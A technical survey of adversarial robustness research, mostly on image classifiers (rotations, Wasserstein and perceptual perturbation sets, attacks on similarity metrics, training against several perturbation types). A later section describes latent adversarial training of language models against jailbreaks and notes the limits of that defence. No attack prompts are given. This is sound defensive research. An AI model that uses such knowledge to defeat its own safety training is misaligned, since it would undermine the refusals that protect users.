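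Xiao and colleagues' gradient-based search succeeded on at least 98.8% of images for every undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 network they tested. This fits the idea that gradient-based search works better with more dimensions, although the comparison with rotations is loose because they set no hard limit on the perturbation. Against networks trained on L∞ perturbations generated with PGD, the attack still succeeded 28% to 50% of the time.

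To check that the altered images looked natural, researchers showed 93 people pairs of ImageNet-style photographs, one original and one altered, for two seconds each. People chose the altered one as more realistic 47% of the time, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference.

### Moving brightness: Wasserstein balls

*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) measures a change by the work needed to turn one image into the other. It treats brightness as a pile of sand on each pixel, scaled so that the total is 1. Moving an amount m over a distance of k pixels takes mk units of work, and the Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to rearrange one image's sand to match the other's.

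Moving a white digit one pixel sideways on a black background gives a distance of 1, since all the brightness moves by one pixel. Within a ball of radius 0.1, an attacker can't make that shift but can move a tenth of the brightness by one pixel, or a twentieth by two. Making the whole image slightly greyer is a small change under L∞ but can be a large one under this distance, because brightness has to move from the light areas to the dark ones.

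Exact projection onto this ball is too slow to repeat at every step of PGD, so Wong and colleagues use a faster approximation and let brightness move only within a 5 × 5 block around each pixel. At radius 0.1, their attack reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 76%, with 80.7% accuracy on unaltered images.

Later attacks showed that this robustness was overstated. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) finds that the approximate projection leaves images well inside the ball, so the attack changes them less than it is allowed to. Hu and colleagues took larger steps in a better direction. Their attack reduced the accuracy of Wong and colleagues' trained CIFAR-10 model to 20%, at a radius where the original attack had left it at 82%.

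Hu and colleagues also found a flaw in the definition. Scaling every image to a total of 1 discards its overall brightness, so the distance between an image and a much darker copy is zero. Dividing every pixel value by 30 made the trained MNIST model mislabel 86% of the test images. They corrected the set by requiring total brightness to stay the same. Training on the corrected set didn't reliably protect against ordinary rotations. It raised accuracy under a fixed 20° rotation from 64% to 71% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 92% to 79% on MNIST.

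### Proving robustness to rotation

It is hard to certify a classifier over a Wasserstein ball with the interval method, which tracks a range of values for each pixel. A single pixel holds so little of the total brightness that emptying it moves the image only a tiny Wasserstein distance. Even a small ball therefore gives each pixel a range too wide to prove anything useful.

Rotations are easier because every pixel depends on the same angle. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues use this in a tool named Super-DeepG (*Certified geometric robustness*, 2026). For each pixel, the tool samples the brightness at several angles and fits one straight line below the samples and another above them. It then moves the lines apart far enough to cover the angles in between.

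To find out how far, it uses a limit on how fast the gap between the brightness and the line can change. If the gap changes by at most 0.2 per degree, it stays within 0.01 of its midpoint value across an interval 0.1° wide. A verifier carries the lines through the network and checks that the correct label's score stays highest.

On the first 100 test images of each dataset, Super-DeepG certified 98% of MNIST digits for all rotations up to 30° either way, and 65% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations up to 10°. The networks labelled 98% and 74% of the unrotated images correctly. It certified 18% of TinyImageNet's small photographs for rotations up to 5°. The MNIST proofs took 0.4 seconds per image, 526 times faster than DeepG, the tool it builds on. These results cover only rotations, so the networks could still be fooled by the combinations of rotation and shift that did most damage in Engstrom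 and colleagues' tests.

In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to a camera that moves or turns in three dimensions while viewing a flat surface, such as a road sign or a runway. For a classifier that judges whether a runway is visible, they certified only 1% of test images under camera rotations of up to 1°. For a set of traffic-sign networks, they certified none under rotations of up to 5°.

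A proof can fail even when no harmful rotation exists. Some of the traffic-sign checks ran out of time, and straight lines fit a pixel's brightness less well over a wide range of angles. Cohen and colleagues reduced the second problem by dividing the MNIST rotations into 1° intervals instead of 6° ones, which raised the certified share from 86% to 98% for the same network.

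## Can a network's own features define which changes are allowed?

A norm compares images pixel by pixel, and a set of rotations leaves out every other kind of change. Comparing a network's internal activations gives a broader measure of change, because a network trained to recognise objects often produces similar activations for images that look alike. The activations an image produces are called its features, and they give its position in feature space.

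Researchers use the phrase "feature-space perturbation" for three different methods:

| Method | What the attacker changes | What the limit applies to | What the search aims for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual set | pixels | movement of the features | a high loss |
| Feature matching | pixels | pixels | features close to another image's |
| Latent perturbation | activations, or a generator's input code | the activations or the code | a high loss |

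The lecture notes by Mądry and colleagues define a simple perceptual set as all images whose activations in one hidden layer of VGG, an image-recognition network, are similar to the original's. The network used to measure similarity stays fixed and needn't be the one under attack. If it is, the choice of layer matters, because a classifier's scores are weighted sums of the activations in its last hidden layer. A tight enough limit on changes to that layer's activations therefore keeps a correct label correct by definition, however fragile the network is.

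### The LPIPS distance

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) bases its set of allowed changes on LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018. LPIPS compares two images in four steps.

1. Run both images through the measuring network and record the activations at several layers. Each layer has a grid of positions, with a list of values at each position.
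2. Scale the list at each position so that its L2 norm is 1.
3. Divide each layer's values by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate.
4. Join all the values into one long vector, φ(x), and take the L2 distance between the two vectors:

d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

Suppose a layer has two positions with two values each. At the first position, one image produces (3, 4) and the other (6, 8). Both become (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1, so this position adds nothing to the distance. At the second position, the images produce (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a squared distance of 2. Dividing by the number of positions gives a squared distance of 1, so the distance is also 1. LPIPS therefore depends on the proportions of the activations at each position, not their overall strength.

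The original version also fits weights to human judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues left out these weights because the distance already works well without them. They usually measured distance with five layers of AlexNet, an early image network, and set the limit at 0.5. Since AlexNet's activations at those layers are never negative, the largest possible distance is √10, or about 3.2.

### Searching a perceptual set

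The attacker now solves

max over x′ of loss(θ, x′, y), subject to ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ ε

where x′ is the altered image. For the loss, Laidlaw and colleagues use the margin, the highest wrong score minus the correct one.

In a norm ball, the PGD step and projection are easy to compute. Here the best step depends on how strongly the features react to each pixel. The Jacobian, J, is a table of these reactions, with a row for each feature and a column for each pixel value. A small change δ moves the features by about Jδ. If g is the gradient of the loss, the best step raises g₁δ₁ + … + g_d δ_d as far as possible while keeping ‖Jδ‖₂ within the step size. The solution points in the direction

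(JᵀJ)⁻¹ g

Suppose the loss has a slope of 1 for both pixels of a two-pixel image, but changing the first pixel moves the features ten times as far as changing the second. The formula gives the direction (0.01, 1), so nearly all of the step goes into the second pixel. The attack favours changes that raise the loss but barely move the measuring network's features.

For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, JᵀJ has about 23 billion entries. Laidlaw and colleagues avoid computing the full matrix by using the conjugate gradient method, which needs only the products of JᵀJ with a few vectors.

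Projection is hard too, because the allowed set needn't be convex and no formula gives its nearest point. One approximation uses Newton's method to look for a nearby allowed image. Another moves the altered image back along a straight line towards the original until the distance is within the limit.

Their second attack replaces the limit with a penalty, much as Carlini and Wagner did for norms:

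max over x′ of loss(θ, x′, y) − λ max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

The penalty is zero inside the set and grows with the distance outside it. The attack starts with λ = 0.01 and multiplies it by 10 whenever the result lies outside the set. After five rounds, it projects the result back into the set if it is still outside. The penalty attack worked much better than perceptual PGD. With the same limit, one network trained to resist perceptual attacks kept 29.2% accuracy under perceptual PGD but only 2.4% under the penalty attack.

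### Perceptual adversarial training

Perceptual adversarial training uses this set in the usual min-max problem. To save time, Laidlaw and colleagues train with a penalty attack that raises λ during a single run and skips the final projection, so some training images fall outside the set.

The distance can come from a separate network such as AlexNet or from the classifier itself. In the second case, the set of allowed perturbations changes during training because the classifier's features do. For testing, Laidlaw and colleagues always used AlexNet, so that the distance measure was the same for every classifier.

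They tested classifiers on ImageNet-100, which contains a tenth of ImageNet's categories, against five attacks. One attack used an L∞ ball, one used an L2 ball, one moved pixels, one shifted colours, and one altered the frequency components that JPEG compression uses. The table's last column gives the share of images that a classifier labelled correctly under all five attacks.

| Training | Unaltered | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | Moved pixels | Colours | All five |
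|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| Perceptual | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |

The perceptual classifier, which used its own features to measure distance, was the most robust to the five together, though it had trained on none of them. A version that used AlexNet's features instead reached 25.5%. On unaltered images, the perceptual classifier was about 16 points less accurate than an ordinarily trained one, which reached 89.1%.

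Laidlaw and colleagues explain the result by noting that the five attacks produce images at very different pixel distances from the originals but at similar LPIPS distances. A pixel-distance ball would have to be huge to cover all five attacks, while an LPIPS ball of moderate radius nearly covers them.

The radius also accounts for part of the gain. On CIFAR-10, training with AlexNet's features gave 27.8% accuracy under four attacks together at a radius of 1, but 16.7% at 0.7. Under an attack that moves pixels, the perceptual classifier had 65% accuracy, compared with 54% for a classifier trained specifically on that attack. The specialised classifier's accuracy rose to 76% when the researchers doubled the limit used in its training.

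### Does the distance match what people see?

Laidlaw and colleagues showed people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online crowdsourcing platform, pairs of photographs made up of an original and an altered version. Each image appeared for one second, with a quarter-second blank between them, and people then said whether the two were the same or different. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering the five attacks and the two perceptual ones at three strengths each. When the two images were identical, people still answered "different" 4.1% of the time.

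Attacks whose images people more often called "different" tended to have a larger average AlexNet distance, with a correlation of 0.94. Even the features of an untrained network matched people's answers better than L2 distance did.

This is good evidence about averages, but an attacker looks for the individual images on which the distance is wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues describe their set as an approximation of all imperceptible changes, but how often people noticed the changes depended on the attack. At an LPIPS radius of 0.5, people said the two images differed in 9% of pairs from perceptual PGD and 27% of pairs from the penalty attack, the strongest attack on this set. At an L∞ radius of 4/255, they said so for 11% of pairs.

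A visible change to a picture may leave its correct label the same. Laidlaw and colleagues asked people whether two pictures looked different, so the answers don't show whether the correct label changed. Sharif and colleagues could check this in their study of pixel norms because they asked people what each picture showed.

### Invisible changes the set leaves out

Small perturbations can also fool the network that measures distance. For example, it can compute a large feature distance between two images that look the same, which excludes a harmless change from the allowed set.

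Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, searched an L∞ ball of radius 0.05 for changes that moved the features as far as possible. This moved nearly every ImageNet-100 validation image more than 0.5 from its original in LPIPS distance. They call the changes nearly imperceptible, but they may be easier to see than that. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.05 is almost 13 brightness levels, and in Laidlaw and colleagues' study, people called 39% of image pairs different when the L∞ limit was 8 levels.

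Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, found the same weakness with smaller changes. They used BAPPS, a dataset in which people choose which of two distorted versions of an image is closer to the original, and kept the 12,227 cases in which everyone agreed. They altered the preferred version, changing each pixel value by less than four brightness levels, until the distance measure placed it farther from the original than the other version. A separate attack changed a single pixel of the 64 × 64 image.

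The table includes SSIM, the structural similarity measure, and DISTS, a network-based measure designed to tolerate small distortions. The last two columns cover only cases where the measure originally matched people's judgments.

| Measure | Agreed with people | Reversed by PGD | Reversed by changing one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | 80% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 81% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92% | 78% | 82% |
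| DISTS | 91% | 21% | 67% |

LPIPS matched human judgement best and was the easiest of these four measures to fool. DISTS matched human judgement almost as well and resisted PGD better than L2 distance did, so a measure can agree closely with people without being weak against PGD. But changing one pixel reversed two thirds of DISTS's correct rankings.

An attacker may be able to fool a similarity measure without access to it. Ghildyal and Liu altered images to fool LPIPS with AlexNet, combining moved pixels with 20 steps of PGD, then tested the images on 18 other measures or variants. The altered images reversed between 10% and 43% of the rankings each one had originally got right.

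### Visible changes the set lets in

The opposite error is a small feature distance between images that look different, which is what feature matching produces. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, start with a source image and choose an unrelated guide image. They then look for a small change to the source that gives it the guide's features:

minimise ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(guide)‖₂², subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 10/255

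Here φ contains the activations of one chosen layer. The search uses no labels, but the network usually gives the altered image the guide's label. In a test on 100 random pairs, using a late layer of the CaffeNet network, CaffeNet gave the altered image the guide's label 95% of the time and never the source's. Other networks gave it the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases.

The altered images' features also resembled those of natural images. Sabour and colleagues found the three training images closest in feature space to each altered image and the three closest to its guide. On CaffeNet, the two sets were identical for 71% of the pairs and shared at least two images for 95%. An altered image that looks like a dog to a person can therefore have photographs of buses as its nearest neighbours in feature space.

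This is a serious problem for a perceptual set based on one late layer. If the guide is a photograph of a bus, the set around it may include a picture of a dog. A classifier that kept the label "bus" for everything in the set would be wrong about the dog. Including earlier layers makes it harder for such a picture to get into the set. When Sabour and colleagues reconstructed images from the activations, those from early layers still resembled the source, even when those from later layers resembled the guide. LPIPS includes early layers, so matching a single late layer isn't enough to make the LPIPS distance small.

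Feature matching also works as an attack on other classifiers. In Sabour and colleagues' tests, other networks mislabelled 54% of the altered images on average, though they usually did not assign the guide's label. *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* describes a later version designed to make other networks assign a chosen label, and reports that it beat competition-winning attacks by more than 30% on measures of success at this task. *FDA* (2019) uses no guide and disrupts the features at every layer.

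### Making the distance harder to fool

The obvious remedy is to train the distance measure adversarially, which is how Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues produced R-LPIPS. They perturbed one of the two distorted images in each BAPPS comparison and trained the measure to still match people's judgements.

They then used R-LPIPS to limit attacks on Laidlaw and colleagues' perceptually trained CIFAR-10 classifiers. With the limit still at 0.5, accuracy under the penalty attack fell from 2.1% to 0.0% for one classifier and from 9.8% to 0.2% for the other. This is weak evidence against perceptual training, because R-LPIPS gives much smaller distances than LPIPS for the same changes, so the same limit allows larger changes.

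Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) showed in *LipSim* that DreamSim, a measure that combines the features of three vision transformers, could place a photograph as far from a nearly identical copy as from a picture of something else. They then trained a new network to imitate DreamSim, with the guarantee that its features never move further than its input does, measured in L2 distance (the network is 1-Lipschitz). Each feature vector f(x) has length 1, and the distance between two images is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors.

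Suppose the distance from a reference image x is 0.3 to image A and 0.5 to image B, so the margin is 0.2. Perturbing the reference by δ changes the margin by at most

‖δ‖₂ × ‖f(A) − f(B)‖₂

If the features of A and B are 0.8 apart, no perturbation with an L2 size below 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, can reverse the ranking.

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, started instead from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They trained its image network adversarially against perturbations in an L∞ ball of radius 4/255 and used the resulting features to measure distance. The table shows how often each measure agreed with people on NIGHTS, another set of three-image comparisons, when an attacker could alter the reference image.

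| Measure | Unaltered | L∞ attack, 4/255 | L2 attack, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% |
| LipSim, most robust version | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% |
| Robust CLIP | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.5% |
| Robust CLIP, also trained on NIGHTS | 95.0% | 87.2% | 84.5% |

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, but here it raised agreement with people from 87.2% to 92.3%, before any training on NIGHTS. Croce and colleagues suggest that this training suppresses features that carry little meaning for people.

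They also tested for the opposite error, where images that look different have similar features. Starting from a grey image, they adjusted the pixels until its features resembled those of a photograph. With ordinary CLIP, the result looked like noise, even though its features were similar to the photograph's. With a robust version of CLIP, the result showed recognisable content from the photograph.

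The gains are smaller on BAPPS, whose comparisons involve distortions such as blur. On BAPPS, the version trained on NIGHTS agreed with people 74.7% of the time, but only 29.2% under the L∞ attack, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

R-LPIPS and robust CLIP also depend on pixel balls, the kind of set they are meant to improve on. They are trained to ignore changes inside such a ball, so someone has to choose its norm and radius. LipSim's guarantee uses the L2 norm. The dependence is looser than in ordinary adversarial training, because the norm defines which changes the measure should ignore, not the limits of the final perturbation set.

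### Learning the set from pairs of images

Some changes, such as fog or a different light source, are easy to photograph or simulate but hard to describe with a formula. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, collect pairs consisting of an image and a changed version of it, and train a generator to make similar changes to new images. The generator G takes an image x and a short list of numbers z, called a latent code. The perturbation set contains everything it can produce from codes of limited size:

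{ G(z, x) : ‖z‖₂ ≤ ε }

The generator is part of a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, one network takes both images in a pair and summarises the change as a code. The generator learns to reproduce the changed image from the original and the code. Another network predicts from the original alone which codes are likely, and training penalises codes that are far from its predictions.

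The attacker then searches over z. The codes lie in an ordinary L2 ball, so the usual PGD step and projection work without the Jacobian calculations that LPIPS needs.

Wong and Kolter give two criteria for a good set. The first, "necessary subset", requires the set to contain a close approximation of each real changed image. This matters for worst-case tests, since a test can't measure robustness to fog if the set leaves out real fog. The second, "sufficient likelihood", requires real changes to be probable when codes are drawn at random, which matters for data augmentation. They prove that good enough training ensures both, though they add that real autoencoders may not reach the theoretical limit.

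Neither criterion directly excludes images whose label has changed. A set containing every possible image would satisfy the first criterion perfectly. The second discourages such a set, because a set that large would spread the probability too thinly, but it doesn't guarantee that every image in a set keeps the original label.

For CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter learned a perturbation set from 12 kinds of blur, weather and digital corruption. A radius of 3.9 includes half of the codes for real corruptions, and even a radius of 10.2 leaves out a quarter.

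| Training | Unaltered | Ordinary corruptions | Worst in set, radius 3.9 | Worst in set, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 67.0% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| L∞ adversarial | 89.7% | 71.2% | 50.7% | 23.6% |
| On the corrupted images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| On random draws from the set | 94.5% | 90.5% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| On the worst images in the set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

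Training on random draws from the learned set worked better than training on the corrupted images themselves, even for ordinary corruptions. Searching for the worst images helped most at the larger radius. The results in the last two columns depend on the generator for both training and testing, so they can't be used to detect real corruptions that it failed to learn. The results on ordinary corruptions don't have this problem.

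In a second experiment, Wong and Kolter learned a set of lighting changes from about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The task was to label the materials in each scene. Compared with training on the photographs directly, adversarial training raised accuracy under the worst lighting in the set from 27.1% to 35.4%, but lowered accuracy under ordinary lighting from 45.2% to 41.7%.

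Other generator-based attacks don't need pairs. Laidlaw and colleagues describe two of them. Dunn and colleagues perturb the activations inside an image generator, and Xu and colleagues perturb an autoencoder's internal representation of an image. The quality of the generator determines whether the results still look like the original.

### Perturbing a language model's activations

An attacker can also perturb the activations of the model under attack, without looking for an input that produces them. This is useful for training language models because text is discrete, and a small gradient step from one word doesn't lead to another. Activations vary continuously, so PGD works on them directly.

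Latent adversarial training splits the model into two parts. The first turns a prompt x into activations f(x), and the second turns the activations into an answer. The inner search adds a perturbation δ to f(x), and the outer step trains the model to behave well despite it. The main reason for perturbing activations, according to *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), is that they represent high-level concepts more abstractly than the input does, so training at this level may change behaviour more lastingly.

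*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) applies the method to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give answers it should refuse. Each training example has a prompt, a harmless answer and a harmful answer. The objective is

min over θ of max over δ of [ loss(harmless answer) − loss(harmful answer) ]

with both losses computed after adding δ to the activations. A low loss means that the model finds an answer likely. The inner search therefore makes the harmful answer more likely and the harmless one less likely, and training pushes the other way. The perturbation has an L2 size below 6 and applies at four points, from the layer that first represents the words to layer 24. Each search takes 16 steps of PGD.

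A user can choose only the prompt, and many of the activations in the ball may not correspond to any prompt. Training against them could waste effort on attacks that nobody can carry out. A jailbreak can also move the activations further than the limit allows, so even perfect robustness inside the ball wouldn't stop it. The method therefore needs testing with real prompts as well as with perturbed activations.

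Recent work varies both the target of the search and the amount of compute used. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* trains on statements from a personality questionnaire. The search looks for a perturbation that makes the model agree with an undesirable statement, and training teaches the model to keep disagreeing. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) trains a smaller, low-rank update instead of all the parameters, and reports a better balance between robustness and compute.

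*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) adds random changes to selected hidden layers, rather than searching for the worst perturbation, and trains the model to still give its original response. After 20 training steps, it blends the trained model with the original to preserve general ability. This takes less compute than running PGD for every example, but random changes may be much less harmful than the worst one in the set.

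## Does robustness to one set of changes carry over to others?

Robustness often carries over only in part, and sometimes resisting one set of changes makes a model weaker against another. For instance, adversarial training in an L∞ ball made a digit classifier easier to fool with small shifts. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, construct data on which this conflict is unavoidable.

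Each of their examples has a label y, equally likely to be 1 or −1, and d + 1 features. The feature x₀ usually equals y and otherwise equals −y. Each of the other features, x₁ to x_d, follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of ηy, where η = α/√d for some constant α. Any one of these other features gives almost no information about the label, but their sum gives a lot.

Suppose d is 10,000 and α is 2, so η is 0.02. For a positive example, the sum of the small features has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the correct label about 98% of the time. An L∞ adversary of radius 0.04 can lower every feature by 0.04. This barely changes x₀, but it moves the mean of the sum from 200 to −200, so the sign is correct only about 2% of the time. An L1 adversary of radius 2 can change x₀ from 1 to −1, but can shift the sum by at most 2. A classifier that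 relies on x₀ therefore resists the L∞ adversary and fails against the L1 adversary, and the reverse is true of a classifier that relies on the sum.

Combining the features doesn't help. An input with x₀ = 1 and small features centred on −0.02 may be a positive example after an L∞ attack on the small features, or a negative example after an L1 attack on x₀. If the L1 adversary always reverses x₀, the two cases produce the same distribution of inputs, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The average of the two adversarial error rates is therefore at least 1/2, which a classifier can match by always answering "positive".

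Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs "mutually exclusive perturbations". They prove nearly the same result for L∞ changes paired with rotations and shifts. In that proof, the features lie on a grid, and a shift can hide x₀ among the others. If the adversary can move x₀ to N positions, the average error is at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks like 1/√N. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 49. They caution that these data are much simpler than photographs, so the theorems don't prove that the same conflict exists for real classifiers.

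### The cost of resisting several sets

When an adversary is allowed a union of perturbation sets, it can use whichever set does the most damage to each image. To measure how much accuracy a network loses by resisting a union, Tramèr and Boneh first trained a specialist network against each set alone. If robustness to one set didn't conflict with robustness to another, one network could match every specialist, and its accuracy on the union could be as high as the lowest specialist's accuracy. The table compares that ceiling with the accuracy of the best network they trained on both sets.

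| Data and sets | Lowest specialist accuracy | One network, union |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ 0.3 with rotations and shifts | 91.4% | 83.8% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 4/255 with L1 7.8 | 66.2% | 61.1% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 4/255 with rotations and shifts | 71.0% | 65.7% |

The drop in accuracy is 5 to 8 percentage points, much smaller than in the theorem. The CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% accuracy on their training images under attack, so the drop reflects poor generalisation. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that such networks may memorise more because they can't find features that resist both kinds of change.

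The result was much worse on MNIST, where accuracy on the union of L∞, L1 and L2 balls was only about 50%. Part of the cause was gradient masking. Networks trained against L∞ changes learn units that output zero until a pixel's brightness exceeds a threshold of about 0.3. An L∞ adversary with a radius of 0.3 can't switch on such a unit from a black pixel. An L1 or L2 adversary can, by brightening a few pixels a lot, but the unit's slope at a black pixel is zero, so a gradient search can't detect this. Training against gradient attacks therefore appeared to succeed, but attacks that use no gradients then broke the networks.

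An adversary can also blend two sets, such as by using half the allowed rotation and half the L∞ radius on the same image. Blending these lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Blending L∞ and L1 changes on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. The smaller drop makes sense for a linear score, because half of one change plus half of the other moves the score by the average of the two full effects, which can't exceed the larger one. This argument doesn't cover rotations, because they aren't additions to the pixels.

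### Three ways to train on a union

The inner maximisation now runs over several sets:

min over θ of E [ max over i of max over δ ∈ Δᵢ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Tramèr and Boneh tried two methods of training against several sets of perturbations. In "max" training, the defender runs a separate attack for each set and trains only on the perturbation with the highest loss. In "avg" training, the defender trains on the perturbations from all the attacks, which lowers the average risk across sets but doesn't directly target the worst set.

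Both methods search each set separately. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, combine the searches in multi steepest descent (MSD). MSD computes one gradient at the current perturbation and uses it to calculate an L∞ step, an L2 step and an L1 step. It projects each result onto the matching ball, keeps the one with the highest loss, and starts the next step from there. A single search can begin with L∞ steps and finish with an L1 step.

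Croce and Hein (2021) later retested these methods in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lₚ-Threat Models* and added a faster one, E-AT, which uses either L1 or L∞ attacks on each batch of images. The table shows accuracy on the union of L∞, L2 and L1 balls. The last column gives the time for one pass through the CIFAR-10 training images when fine-tuning an existing robust network. One pass took 151 seconds with L∞ attacks alone.

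| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, retest | Time per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 42.1% | 34.9% | 44.0% | 466 s |
| Avg | 34.9% | 40.6% | 40.1% | 479 s |
| MSD | 58.4% | 47.0% | 43.9% | 306 s |
| E-AT | – | – | 42.4% | 160 s |

In the original tests, MSD did clearly better than max and avg training, and which of those two did better depended on the dataset. In the retest, max training did as well as MSD. The most likely explanation is that max training is harder to get right. Maini and colleagues report that it passed 40% accuracy with only a tenth of the settings they tried, while MSD passed 50% in about 40% of its runs. Since both methods aim at the same maximum, we expect the gap to close when max training works properly.

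### When L1 and L∞ robustness imply L2 robustness

E-AT produces L2 robustness without training on L2 attacks. The reason is geometric, and *Provable robustness against all adversarial lₚ-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019) explains it for the case where neither the L1 ball nor the L∞ ball contains the other.

With the usual CIFAR-10 radii of 8/255 for L∞ and 12 for L1, a model that is robust in both balls is robust in any L2 ball that fits inside their union. To find the largest one, look for the shortest perturbation outside both balls. It has one value just over 8/255 and spreads the remaining L1 size evenly over the other 3,071 values, about 0.004 each. Its L2 size is

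√(ε∞² + (ε₁ − ε∞)²/(d − 1)) ≈ 0.22

This is less than half the usual L2 radius of 0.5. For a linear classifier, though, the guarantee extends further. If such a classifier gives the right label at two points, it gives the right label everywhere on the line between them. Robustness in both balls therefore implies robustness in their convex hull, which contains every blend of an L1 change and an L∞ change. When ε₁/ε∞ is a whole number, the largest L2 ball inside the hull has a radius of exactly √(ε₁ε∞), and here that is a good approximation:

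√(12 × 8/255) ≈ 0.61

A linear classifier that resists both attacks also resists L2 changes of up to 0.5. The hull radius doesn't depend on the number of pixels, while the union radius shrinks as images get larger.

A ReLU network is linear only within regions of its input space, so the guarantee holds around an input if the region containing it is large enough. The 2019 method pushes the edges of these regions and the decision boundary away from the training images in L1 and L∞ distance. It produced the first networks with useful proofs of robustness for every Lp norm with p ≥ 1, though only for small networks and fairly small radii.

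For larger networks the hull is a rule of thumb, and a reasonable test supports it. Croce and Hein fine-tuned a network with several pairs of radii, from 16/255 in L∞ with 6 in L1 to 4/255 with 24. The pairs have nearly the same hull radius, but their union radius ranges from 0.13 to 0.44. The networks were about equally robust to L2 attacks, as expected from their hull radii. In a separate comparison, a network trained from scratch with E-AT had 66.4% accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5, close to the 68.7% of a network trained on L2 attacks.

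Fine-tuning makes E-AT practical for large networks. Three passes raised one network's accuracy on the union from 8.1% to 51.2%, but lowered its accuracy under L∞ attacks from 65.6% to 54.3%. On ImageNet, a single pass raised a vision transformer's union accuracy from 2.7% to 26.7%.

### Changes that nobody trained on

A defender who trains on a union of sets still has to list those sets in advance. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, measured robustness to sets that aren't on the list. They trained networks on ImageNet-100 and tested them against L1 changes, elastic warping, changes to JPEG frequencies, simulated fog, simulated snow, and a striped texture known as Gabor noise. In each case they searched for the most harmful version.

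Because some attacks are stronger than others, the score is a network's total accuracy across six strengths of an attack, divided by the total of the best accuracies that adversarial training against the same attack achieved at those strengths. A score of 100 means the network did as well as the best networks trained against that attack. The table gives L∞ radii in brightness levels.

| Training | Unaltered accuracy | Score, L∞ | Mean score, six unseen attacks |
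|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, radius 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| L∞, radius 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, radius 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, radius 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, best radius | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L∞ and L2, best radii | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Training with a small L∞ radius helps against all the attacks, but increasing the radius beyond about 8 levels lowers the mean score on unseen attacks. Tests with only L∞ attacks would show the network improving up to a radius of 16. Adding L∞ attacks to L2 training doubled the computation and gained 0.2 points.

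Training without any attack also helped somewhat. AugMix, which blends random distortions of each training image, raised the mean score of an ordinary ImageNet network from 13.2 to 23.2. The network's accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 94.2% to 95.1%, whereas adversarial training lowers it.

Croce and Hein found more benefit from training on several norms. They tested CIFAR-10 networks against eight unseen attacks, including snow, fog, small patches and altered image borders. A network counted as correct on an image only if it withstood all eight. Networks trained on a single norm were correct on 2.0% to 8.6% of images, a perceptually trained network on 8.0%, and the E-AT network, which was trained on several norms, on 15.9%.

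These results are hard to reconcile with those of Kang and colleagues, who found that combining L∞ and L1 training was worse than L1 training alone. The two groups used different images, attack strengths and training schemes, and neither tested which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

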